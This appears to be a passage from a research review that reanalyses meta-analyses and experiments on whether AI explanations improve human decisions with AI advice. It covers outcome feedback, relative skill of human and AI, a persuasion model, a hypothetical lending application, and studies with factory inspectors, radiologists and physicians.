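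### Whether to study explanations less

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no difference on average, and conclude that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize this line of inquiry". They suggest that researchers instead study how well the human and the AI each perform alone, what type of task they do, and how they divide the work.

Direct estimates show that explanations have a small average benefit, but other features of the experiments are associated with much larger differences. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the effect of working with AI was 0.19, measured against whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. In tasks where people made a decision, it was −0.27. This difference of 0.46 is about ten times the difference between AIs with and without explanations.

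However, Vaccaro and colleagues apply an uneven standard. They describe all three of their suggested topics as "significant" moderators, but in their results division of labour, like explanations, was not significant. Only three experiments had a planned division of labour, and they supplied four effects with an average of 0.22 and an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. That is a reason to run more experiments, but it is far less evidence than they had on explanations.

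In one of the three experiments, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of each patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for the therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. The therapists could correct the AI only because they could see some of its analysis, so researchers who want to divide work between people and AIs will probably have to keep studying what an AI should reveal about its reasoning.

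The 2024 analysis also codes explanations only as present or absent. An average near zero could combine benefits for some tasks with losses for others. Nguyen and colleagues found both when they showed similar images for everyday objects and for dogs. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that features interact, for example that explanations matter more with some types of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

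According to *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, a referee asked for a correlational analysis of which study features go with success, and thought a natural next step would be to isolate those features and test them causally. Researchers had already run many such tests of explanations, in experiments with an advice-only condition. Those experiments are a better basis than the correlational analysis for deciding how much more research to do on explanations. They support doing fewer studies that just add another kind of highlighting to another task, and more that test when an explanation helps people catch errors.

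### A different result for generative AI

Two years later, Vaccaro and colleagues found with AutoAnalysis that explanations did seem to matter, as people improved more over working alone when the AI gave one (p = 0.002).

AutoAnalysis is a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep updating. The researchers started it with 1,759 papers from database searches and earlier reviews on subjects such as education, programming and medicine. The agents then followed citations to and from these papers, which brought the total to 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts and 420 after reading the full texts. By October 26, 2026, they had extracted 1,955 effects from these papers. The papers all study generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and hardly any were in the 2024 synthesis.

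The overall results resemble those of 2024. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 effects include a measurement of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on much less data.

The text of the article gives a p-value for the effect of explanations but not its size. The p-value allows a rough estimate:

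1. A p-value of 0.002 means that the difference is about 3.1 times its standard error.
2. The confidence interval for the overall average of 0.53 implies a standard error of about 0.04.
3. If half the experiments had explanations, the standard error of the difference would be about twice that, or 0.08. If only a tenth had them, it would be about 0.14.
4. The difference is therefore somewhere around 0.25 to 0.4.

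This assumes that few experiments included both kinds of AI. If many did, the standard error and the difference would be smaller. Still, the result seems to be several times Haag's direct estimate of 0.09, and that gap needs an explanation.

Generative AI may give better explanations, but direct experiments on language-model explanations point to accuracy gains of three percentage points at most. These explanations could produce gains that highlighted words would not, because a chatbot can explain its advice in ordinary sentences and often includes extra help with the task. If it suggests a diagnosis and describes which symptoms fit, it gives a doctor medical information as well as a reason for the suggestion. For a student or a programmer, the explanation may be the main thing they wanted.

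The choice of baseline can't explain why the new result differs from the 2024 one, because the earlier synthesis also compared both kinds of AI with people alone and found almost no difference. But this choice makes the new result harder to interpret, because the AIs that gave explanations may have been more capable. If so, explanations would probably seem to help a lot compared with people alone, and to help less or even hurt against the better-alone baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues report roughly this pattern, with a benefit only against people alone. However, they had so few measurements of AIs working alone that they could easily have missed a benefit against the other baseline. With so few measurements, it is also impossible to check across most of the data whether the AIs with explanations were more capable.

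Other differences between the experiments could have the same effect. Crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001), so explanations would look better if researchers tested them less often on crowdworkers. Smaller experiments found larger gains over people alone, which could also favour explanations if the experiments that included them were small. AutoAnalysis examines each feature separately, so it cannot separate the effects of features that tend to occur together, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't correct for testing many features, but this matters less because a p-value of 0.002 would remain significant after even a strict correction for 25 tests.

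The agents might also have misread papers. Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI from a different developer check random samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 percent of those based on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or group sizes. With a sample of only 30, the agents could still have made such errors in up to a tenth of all papers, and the check doesn't show whether they correctly recorded which AIs gave explanations.

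Even so, automated coding probably did not cause the difference. In *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models*, Bobrovitz (2025) found that an automated system extracted data with 93.1 percent accuracy, compared with 79.7 percent for human reviewers. If the agents sometimes randomly confused AIs that gave explanations with those that didn't, the difference between the two groups would shrink. To create a false benefit, the agents would have to record explanations more often in experiments that went well.

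Differences between the experiments are therefore the most likely reason for much of the result, though a real benefit from explanations that help with the task itself may also contribute. AutoAnalysis could test this by estimating the effect only from experiments that compared the same generative AI with and without explanations.

### Experiments that told participants the right answer

Berger and colleagues propose a different reason why explanations did so little in the 2024 data, which is that people may need outcome feedback to learn how to use them. In the beer-review task, for example, a participant who is told the right answers might notice after a dozen reviews that the AI tends to be wrong when it highlights words only in the first sentence. Without that feedback, the participant would struggle to notice this, and the highlighting would give little help in deciding when to overrule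 the AI.

To test the idea, they went back to the 74 papers and recorded whether participants received feedback. Two researchers coded each paper independently. Only 10 of the papers had conditions with feedback, almost always after every decision. These are the average effects against the better-alone baseline:

| | Effects | Average (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
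| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. If the model's assumptions hold, the true average is inside it with 95 percent probability. Berger and colleagues fitted many models, some in which feedback mattered and some in which it didn't, and gave more weight to those that fitted the data better.

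In experiments where the AI gave explanations, results were 0.60 better with feedback (0 to 0.94). The Bayes factor was 21, so the data were 21 times as likely under models in which feedback made a difference as under models in which it didn't. In experiments without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

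The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than a Bayes factor of 21 suggests. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so this result, too, comes from comparing different experiments. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also added other features of the experiments to the model one at a time to see whether any could explain the result, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But this check can't rule out a combination of features, or a feature that nobody coded.

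This is a serious problem because the 24 effects come from very few papers. Berger and colleagues list ten papers with feedback, only four of which tested explanations. Those four supply 55 effects, including effects from conditions without explanations, and 48 of them come from Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues.

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations. This was easier to achieve because people and the AI were about equally accurate on the chosen cases. In the experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, and those who saw its explanations were still 9 to 11 points less accurate than the AI. The positive average of 0.30 must therefore come from the other three papers, and probably depends heavily on how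 Bansal and colleagues chose their cases.

In both papers, the groups without explanations got feedback too, so the experiments also directly test whether explanations help people who get feedback. Neither paper found a clear benefit, and neither did Marusich and colleagues, who also gave feedback after each case. So feedback doesn't seem to be enough to make explanations useful, at least within the 20 to 50 cases of a typical experiment.

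Berger and colleagues reasonably reply that most studies report only average accuracy over the whole session, which mixes early cases, when people have had little chance to learn, with later ones. In three studies with data on individual cases, they found that people learned over time to follow an AI that was better than they were, if the experiment gave them informative signals. A benefit from explanations might likewise appear only in later cases. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups with and without explanations on the last cases of a long session.

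The numbers of effects also need checking. The 24 and 148 effects with explanations add up to 172, but the 2024 preprint counted only 142. Berger and colleagues took this coding from the public 2024 data and don't explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues may have revised their data after the preprint, or one of the counts may be wrong. Berger and colleagues also count 98 effects with feedback, but the numbers they list for the ten papers add up to only 68. Both gaps are 30, which may be a coincidence. Each gap is larger than the whole group with both explanations and feedback, so someone should resolve them before relying on the estimate of 0.30.

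A proper test of the idea would have four groups: advice only or advice with explanations, each with or without feedback. Researchers would compare how much explanations improve accuracy when people get feedback and when they don't. With about 90 people per group, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between those two effects. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, they would need about 350 per group.

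Even if feedback works, many people who use AI advice rarely get it. A doctor can find out within weeks whether a patient came back to hospital, but a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. Berger and colleagues note that feedback also teaches people little when it is late or noisy, or when nothing they can see predicts the outcome. Practice on old cases with known outcomes could remove the delay. It would help the judge less, because those outcomes are known only for defendants who were released.

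### Experiments that give participants too little information

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) raise a more general objection in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful*. As Berger and colleagues summarise it, researchers are too quick to conclude that people are biased in how they take AI advice, because in many experiments even a perfectly rational person couldn't have worked out the right response from the information available. The criticism applies to some of the studies in the 2024 synthesis.

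A hypothetical version of the student task shows why this matters for explanations. The AI predicts whether each of 100 students will pass and explains each prediction by naming the fact that counted most.

1. In 60 cases, the explanation names study time, and the AI is right in 57 of them.
2. In the other 40, it names the parents' education, and the AI is right in only 18.
3. On their own, participants are right 65 percent of the time in both kinds of case.

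The best strategy is to follow the AI when its explanation is study time and ignore it when its explanation is the parents' education. This gives 57 + 26 = 83 correct answers. But participants can't know this unless someone tells them how often the AI is right in each kind of case or they see the outcomes. If they know only that the AI is right 75 percent of the time overall, the best they can do is always follow it, and they get 75 right with or without the explanation. The experiment would then find that the explanation has no added effect, even though the information in it could have produced eight more correct answers.

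On this view, an experiment that finds no benefit doesn't show that people used the explanations badly or that the explanations contained nothing useful. Pooling more experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle either question, because it would only give a more precise estimate of what explanations add when people don't know how to interpret them.

The objection doesn't make the pooled estimates wrong. In the direct comparison, both groups know equally little about the AI, so the difference between them is the effect of adding explanations under those conditions. The estimates are directly relevant to anyone who plans to give an AI to users who get no training or feedback, because the conditions will be much the same. The objection applies more to general claims that explanations can't help, or that people inevitably rely on AI too much.

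The objection also can't explain every disappointing result. People bring their own knowledge to many of these tasks, such as what a parrot looks like or whether a review ends in complaints. Even without knowing the AI's record, they can sometimes see that an explanation makes no sense. The objection also applies less to experiments that gave feedback, such as those by Alufaisan and colleagues.

Researchers could make such results easier to interpret by calculating in advance how accurate an ideal participant could be with and without the explanations, given only what real participants will know. If the explanations could add eight percentage points and people gain one, the next step is to find out why people don't use the information. If the explanations couldn't improve accuracy, the researchers need to change them or tell participants more before running the experiment.

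## Whether the AI or the human is better alone

The best predictor found so far of how well people and AI do together is which of them is more accurate alone. In their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues split their 370 effects this way. These are the averages for people working with AI, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | AI better alone (249 effects) | Human better alone (121 effects) |
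|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Against the better-alone baseline | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

When the AI was better, working with it helped people a lot, but they still did worse than the AI on its own. When the human was better, the two together did better than either alone.

For the 121 effects where the human was better, the human alone is also the baseline for "better alone", so 0.40 and 0.46 estimate the same thing. They differ because each row comes from a separate model, and each experiment's weight depends on how widely the effects in that row vary.

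There are many exceptions to both patterns. If the true effects within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, as the 2024 data roughly imply, people working with a better AI would outperform the AI alone in about 30 percent of settings. People who are better than their AI would do worse with it than alone about as often. The 0.74 may also be too high, because small experiments reported larger gains over people alone than big ones did (p = 0.0016). Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when the comparison was with whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone.

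When the AI is better alone, the result is expected, because someone who sometimes follows a better adviser, without knowing when the adviser is right, will end up between their own accuracy and the adviser's. The result for better humans is more surprising, since mixing in a weaker adviser's answers should make people less accurate unless they choose well when to listen. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, but didn't test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

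In the October 2026 AutoAnalysis data on generative AI, relative skill was again the strongest predictor of how much people gained over working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved by a wide margin when the AI was better than they were, but not when they were better than the AI (p = 0.007). This pattern appeared mainly in decision tasks, where the AI's lead over people was larger than in creative tasks. The finding agrees with the 2024 result for AIs that are better than people, but gives less support to the idea that people gain much from an AI that is worse than they are.

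All of these figures cover people working with AI, whether or not the AI explained its advice, so they don't show what explanations add.

### One AI, three tasks

To illustrate the split, Vaccaro and colleagues use an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They paid 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk two dollars each to label 30 items. Some people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, some identified birds, and some classified satellite images. The AI was simulated and equally accurate in all three tasks, so the main difference was how good people were without it:

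| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Satellite images | 73% | about 90% | no significant change |

The first two rows fit the split well. But the experiment had two groups that used AI, and the figures of 69 and 90 percent seem to come from the group that was also told, for 10 of the 30 items, how unreliable the AI was on items of that type (for example, that it was only 20 percent accurate). The published confidence intervals for this group's gain over unaided people are 6 to 22 points for reviews and 0 to 16 points for birds. Their midpoints, 14 and 8, are close to the table's gains of 14 and 9 points. The other group, which saw only the AI's predictions, did not do significantly better overall than unaided people in any task.

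This makes the experiment weaker evidence for the hypothesis about better judgement. The AI often confused two similar kinds of woodpecker, which unaided people could usually tell apart. People who saw only its predictions did significantly worse on these woodpeckers than people with no AI. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, but they didn't know when to overrule it until the researchers told them where it was weak. In the satellite task, people were further ahead of the AI but gained nothing overall, perhaps because they were already near the maximum score.

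People can leave much useful information unused, as they did in the review task. Each review was either real or fake, so if the AI is right on only 20 percent of a certain type, the opposite answer is right on 80 percent. Someone who chose the opposite answer for the two weak types, and followed the AI on everything else, would have been right on 26 of 30 reviews, or 87 percent. People with the descriptions were right on 69 percent. They did no better on the 10 reviews that carried a warning, and improved mainly by following the AI more on the other 20, where it was right 95 percent of the time.

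These results are fairly uncertain because each group had about 25 people. Cabrera and colleagues also told participants that the AI was 90 percent accurate, when it was right on 73 percent of the items. The descriptions cover how often the AI is right rather than why it gave a particular answer, so they are not explanations in the usual sense.

### Nobody has pooled the added effect by relative skill

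None of the meta-analyses splits the added effect of explanations by whether the AI or the human is better alone, and no other published analysis seems to. That split is needed to learn whether explanations help more when the AI is better.

Haag considered the AI's accuracy as a possible moderator but couldn't test it. Haag explains this and several other omissions together, saying that most studies didn't report these features or the studies were too similar to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues tested explanations and relative skill separately in both their syntheses, so their results don't show whether explanations mattered more when the AI was better or when the human was. Berger and colleagues combined features only to check their result on outcome feedback.

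Someone could use the public 2024 data to do a rough version of the missing analysis. Until someone does, the best approach is to work out what effect relative skill should have and compare that prediction with individual experiments.

### How more agreement changes accuracy

Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. People make the correct final decision in a share *p* of the cases where it is right, and a share *q* of the cases where it is wrong. Then:

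team accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

In a task with two options, agreeing with the AI is correct when it is right and a mistake when it is wrong. If an explanation raises agreement by five percentage points on every case, *p* goes up by five points and *q* goes down by five:

change in accuracy = 5a − 5(1 − a) = 5 × (2a − 1)

| Accuracy of the AI | Change in team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +4 points |
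| 80% | +3 points |
| 67% | +1.7 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −1 point |

With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the explanation adds three points because people agree with the AI more often and most of what they agree with is correct. They have become no better at telling good advice from bad. The average added effect in Haag's synthesis is only about one point, and with such an AI, an increase in agreement of less than two points would be enough to produce it.

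How often people follow the AI also limits how accurate they can be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the limits for an AI that is right two thirds of the time. If people follow two thirds of its recommendations, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent, depending on which recommendations they reject. If they follow 90 percent, the range narrows to between 57 and 77 percent. (The article gives the lower limit as 43.3 percent, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) The more often people follow the AI, the less their own judgement can move their accuracy above or below the AI's.

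An equal rise on every case is often unrealistic. If people already follow 98 percent of the correct advice, they can't follow another five points of it. It may be more natural to suppose that a persuasive explanation makes people give in on some share *c* of the cases where they would have disagreed with the AI:

1. People wrongly reject correct advice in a × (1 − p) of all cases. When they give in, they gain a correct answer.
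2. They correctly reject wrong advice in (1 − a) × q of all cases. When they give in, they lose a correct answer.
3. If they give in on the same share of both, the change is c × [a(1 − p) − (1 − a)q]. This simplifies to c × (a − T), where T is their accuracy with advice only.

An explanation that only persuades people moves their accuracy towards the AI's. It helps if the AI is more accurate than people who already have its advice, and hurts if the AI is less accurate than they are. This also holds for tasks with more than two options.

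Together with the 2024 split, this predicts that persuasion should raise people's accuracy when the AI is better alone, because people working with the AI are then usually less accurate than the AI by itself. Where the human is better alone, people working with the AI usually beat it, so persuasion should lower their accuracy. If Cabrera and colleagues had added explanations that made people give in to the AI on a fifth of their disagreements, accuracy would have risen by just under one point for the hotel reviews and fallen by more than three points for the birds.

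Some evidence suggests that explanations lead people to give in on a share of their disagreements with the AI. When Marusich and colleagues added language-model explanations, much of the rise in agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. People disagree more often with wrong advice to begin with, so giving in on a share of disagreements would produce this pattern.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) reports a study in which the AI was right for four of every five patients. Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI from 72 percent to 78 or 79 percent, depending on the format, and their accuracy rose from 58 percent to 60 or 62 percent. If we treat this as a two-option task, the same rise in agreement whether the AI was right or wrong would add about four points to accuracy. The observed gains of two and four points were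 not statistically significant, and they are not evidence that people became better at judging the advice.

The formula also shows how the choice of test cases can hide an explanation's effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people were right 37.0 percent of the time alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been about 76 percent accurate in the past, but it must have been right on only about 52 percent of the test cases. That is the share at which people's accuracy with the AI's answer, 64.8 percent when the AI was right and 33.7 percent when it was wrong, averages to 49.8 percent. With that mix, even a very persuasive explanation would barely have changed overall accuracy. The same explanation could look useful in everyday work, where the AI is right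 more often.

### Bansal and colleagues' test with evenly matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments because they had noticed this problem in earlier work. They list seven studies with accuracy figures or similar measures in which people did better with an AI that gave explanations than with no AI. In all seven, the AI alone did better still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than they are, people can improve a great deal just by agreeing with it more often.

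To make blind agreement less rewarding, they measured how accurate people were without help and then chose cases on which the AI did about as well:

| Task | People alone, in the pilot | AI on the chosen cases | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 87% | 84% | 50 |
| Book reviews | 85% | 84% | 50 |
| Law-school admission questions | 67% | 65% | 20 |

Each group had about 100 people. In the review tasks, they earned five cents for each correct answer, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90 percent right or a dollar if they got more than 95 percent right. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 84 percent right and earned no extra bonus.

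One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first supported only the AI's answer, and the second supported the two most likely answers. The third, called adaptive, explained only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and both answers when it wasn't.

Adding explanations for the AI's answer to confidence scores did not detectably improve people's accuracy. The one-point drop for beer reviews was not significant (p = 0.24), nor were the differences for books (p = 0.22) and law-school questions (p = 0.64).

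For beer reviews and law-school questions, these explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on those 42 would offset a loss of about five points on the other 8.

The persuasion formula fits the beer result. People shown confidence scores were five points more accurate than the AI, so giving in to it on a fifth of their disagreements would lower their accuracy by one point, the difference Bansal and colleagues observed. This isn't strong confirmation, because a one-point difference could easily be due to chance and the one-fifth rate was chosen to fit.

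Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people were about 5 percent more accurate with an explanation than with only a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. After seeing a few obvious errors, people may have learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of participants' comments, 30 percent of those in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent for beer and 11 percent for the law-school questions. Average accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of relative skill, because even when people and AIs are equally accurate on two tasks, explanations may be more useful in the one where people can recognise the AI's mistakes.

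The adaptive explanations were meant to reduce blind agreement, and they did make people agree less when the AI was unsure, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. This may be because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews where it was least confident. If people agreed five percentage points less often on all 25, they would lose about two points of accuracy on those reviews. To gain accuracy, they would have to become more sceptical mainly when the AI was wrong.

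The confidence scores made this a demanding test of explanations because they already helped some people decide when to trust the AI. About a quarter of those who mentioned using the scores described becoming wary below a cut-off, typically between 80 and 90 percent. Every group with AI saw the scores, so the experiments can't show whether explanations would have helped people who didn't see them.

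They also can't show that relative skill caused the disappointing result, because people and the AI were about equally accurate in all three tasks. For that, we need to compare them with experiments in which the AI was further ahead or behind. Five experiments covered earlier have the necessary figures. The persuasion formula predicts a gain when the AI is more accurate than people in the advice-only condition, and a loss when it is less accurate:

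| Task | AI alone | Advice only | AI's lead over advice only | Added by explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 70% | +14 | +3.0 |
| Fat content of meals | 75% | 68% | +7 | +6.0 |
| Reoffending | 69% | 63.9% | +5 | −3.9 |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 89% | −5 | −1 |
| Toxic comments | 37.5% | 52.5% | −15 | −0.2 |

The effect is in the predicted direction in four of the five tasks. The exception is the reoffending task, where the reported loss is probably too large. Random guessing would get at least four of five directions right about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that relative skill matters.

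Persuasion can't explain all of these results. In the meal experiment, persuasion alone could produce a six-point gain only if people gave in to the AI on about six of every seven disagreements. They would then have caught at most 14 percent of the AI's mistakes. But they were right about half the time or more when the AI was wrong, so if the gain is real, the explanations must also have improved their judgement.

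Explanations may also help more when the AI is more accurate than the person because they are more likely to contain information the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses the review data from Bansal and colleagues along with an experiment on spotting deceptive text. Explanations reliably improved decisions about deceptive text but not about the sentiment of reviews, where they contained little that people couldn't see for themselves. Most people can tell whether a review is positive, but they are close to chance at telling whether a hotel review is fake. Highlighting suspicious words could make them more accurate by persuading them to follow the AI, by showing them what to look for, or both.

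To separate these possibilities, researchers need to report how accurate people are on the cases the AI gets wrong. People will get fewer of those cases right if explanations only persuade them, but should get at least as many right as before if explanations teach them something about the task. To test the role of relative skill, researchers could draw cases from a single pool so that the AI is right on 90 percent of them for some participants and 60 percent for others, and randomly assign half of each group to see explanations. If explanations made people five points more likely to agree with the AI on every case, accuracy would rise by four points in the first group and one in the second. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting that three-point difference with 80 percent probability would take about 350 people in each of the four conditions.

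## Applying the estimate to a real system

A hypothetical lender has 40 loan officers who decide on 10,000 applications a month. The officers already see an AI's prediction of whether each applicant will repay, and the lender is considering adding an explanation to each prediction. The AI is right in 80 percent of cases, and the officers with its predictions are right in 75 percent. Their scores on a test of about 30 cases have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

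Because the officers already have the advice, the lender needs the comparison with advice only. Someone who used Haag's effect of 0.52 against people working alone would expect 520 more correct decisions a month, but most of that benefit comes from advice the lender already provides. The added effect of explanations gives much smaller numbers:

| Estimate | Effect (g) | Change in correct decisions per month | Range |
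|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all experiments | 0.09 | +90 | +10 to +160 |
| Average without high-risk experiments | 0.07 | +70 | −10 to +150 |
| Average of low-risk experiments only | 0.05 | +50 | −40 to +140 |
| One new setting | 0.09 | +90 | −350 to +530 |

The last row applies to a single lender and uses the rough prediction interval for the 2026 data. The best guess is 90 more correct decisions a month, but explanations would make decisions less accurate in about a third of similar settings.

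These forecasts use the standard deviation of scores on a short test, like the tests in the experiments. Over a whole month, the officers' scores would have a standard deviation of only about 7 points, and using that figure would wrongly cut the forecast from 90 decisions to about 60.

Explanations also take time to read. If they add five seconds per application, the officers spend 14 more hours a month, or about nine minutes for each additional correct decision. That time is worth spending if a wrong decision costs thousands of dollars, but not if a colleague catches most mistakes later.

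### Adjusting for the setting

There is no formula for adjusting the average to a particular lender, because nobody has pooled the added effect by the features that probably matter most. The lender can still work out whether some of those features would raise or lower the effect. Its officers are five points less accurate than the AI, so explanations that only persuaded them to accept the AI's answer in a fifth of their disagreements with it would raise their accuracy by one point. If the officers were right in 85 percent of cases, they would be more accurate than the AI, and the same explanations would lower their accuracy by one point.

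In the closest experiment, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan requests. Counterfactuals improved accuracy, although people found them harder to understand than explanations showing which facts counted most, which did not improve it. I would not choose a format from this result, since each of the six conditions had only about 48 people and counterfactuals show no benefit in the pooled data.

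The officers are also experienced, whereas most of the pooled experiments tested laypeople. Experiments with experts have produced some of the largest gains on record and several results near zero.

### Experiments with experts

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found large gains in two randomised experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. All the workers saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All saw a similar score, and some also saw a heatmap.

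| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

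Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory (confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). The published test statistics imply effect sizes of about 1.0 for the factory and 0.5 for the radiologists, so the factory result is more than ten times the pooled average. The median error rate in the factory fell five-fold, but the mean fell only about three-fold, from 11.4 to 3.7 percent, probably because a few workers with heatmaps still made many mistakes.

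In the factory, heatmaps helped people both to follow correct advice and to overrule wrong advice. The evidence on wrong advice is limited, because the AI's published error rates imply that it misjudged only about five of the 200 boards. Radiologists with heatmaps rejected correct advice 35 percent less often than the group that saw only the score, but wrong advice only 12 percent less often, so they didn't simply become more compliant. Rejecting wrong advice less often had little effect on their accuracy, because the AI was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays.

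The radiologists' whole gain came from fewer false alarms. With heatmaps, the share of lesion-free X-rays they judged correctly rose from about 68 to 77 percent, but the share of lesions they found stayed the same. The heatmaps would therefore not have helped a hospital whose main goal was to miss fewer lesions achieve that goal.

Senoner and colleagues argue that a realistic estimate of what explanations add requires testing experts on real tasks, and that earlier studies typically used laypeople or oversimplified tasks. But expertise probably wasn't the main reason for the large effect in their own study, because when they repeated the factory task with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers.

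A more likely reason is that the heatmap gave people information they needed for the task. Inspectors had about 10 seconds per image, and a low score meant only that something might be wrong somewhere on the board. The heatmap showed them which spot to check. A loan officer can read a dozen facts about an applicant unaided, so highlighting three of them would probably help much less.

The factory result has other limits. Senoner and colleagues note that 14 percent of the images in both experiments had defects or lesions, more than these experts would normally see. They also excluded eight of the 56 workers, six for running out of time and two for approving every board. The results held when they included these workers, so the exclusions probably didn't create the effect.

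Several other clinical experiments found little or no benefit. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and since the conditions came in that order, practice may account for part of it. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports that AI support, with or without heatmaps, had limited impact on how well clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from facial photographs.

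*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians, who named the skin disease shown in each of 12 photographs. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. An AI prediction with a confidence score raised this by about 26 percentage points. When an explanation written by a language model was added, the gain was about 18 points. The difference of −8.1 points has an interval from −20.7 to 4.4, so the explanations may have reduced accuracy considerably or improved it slightly.

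Wrong advice barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But the physicians started at 11.5 percent, so they had little accuracy to lose. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that the students deferred to the AI more often. Their measure counts people as deferential if they missed every case where the AI was wrong, so it also includes people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer. It would be risky for the lender to assume that experience will protect its officers from persuasive but wrong explanations.

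### Explanations written by language models

Many new systems would have a language model write the explanation, and the meta-analyses that compare explanations directly with advice only barely cover these. Xu and colleagues ran a larger experiment on them with 623 laypeople, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. The table shows how much each kind of AI support changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI:

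| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction and confidence score, the written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. The net gain was 2.9 points because the AI was usually right. The overall differences between formats were not significant, but the larger drop on wrong advice was (p = 0.035). If the AI had been right less than about 58 percent of the time, the same explanations would have lowered overall accuracy.

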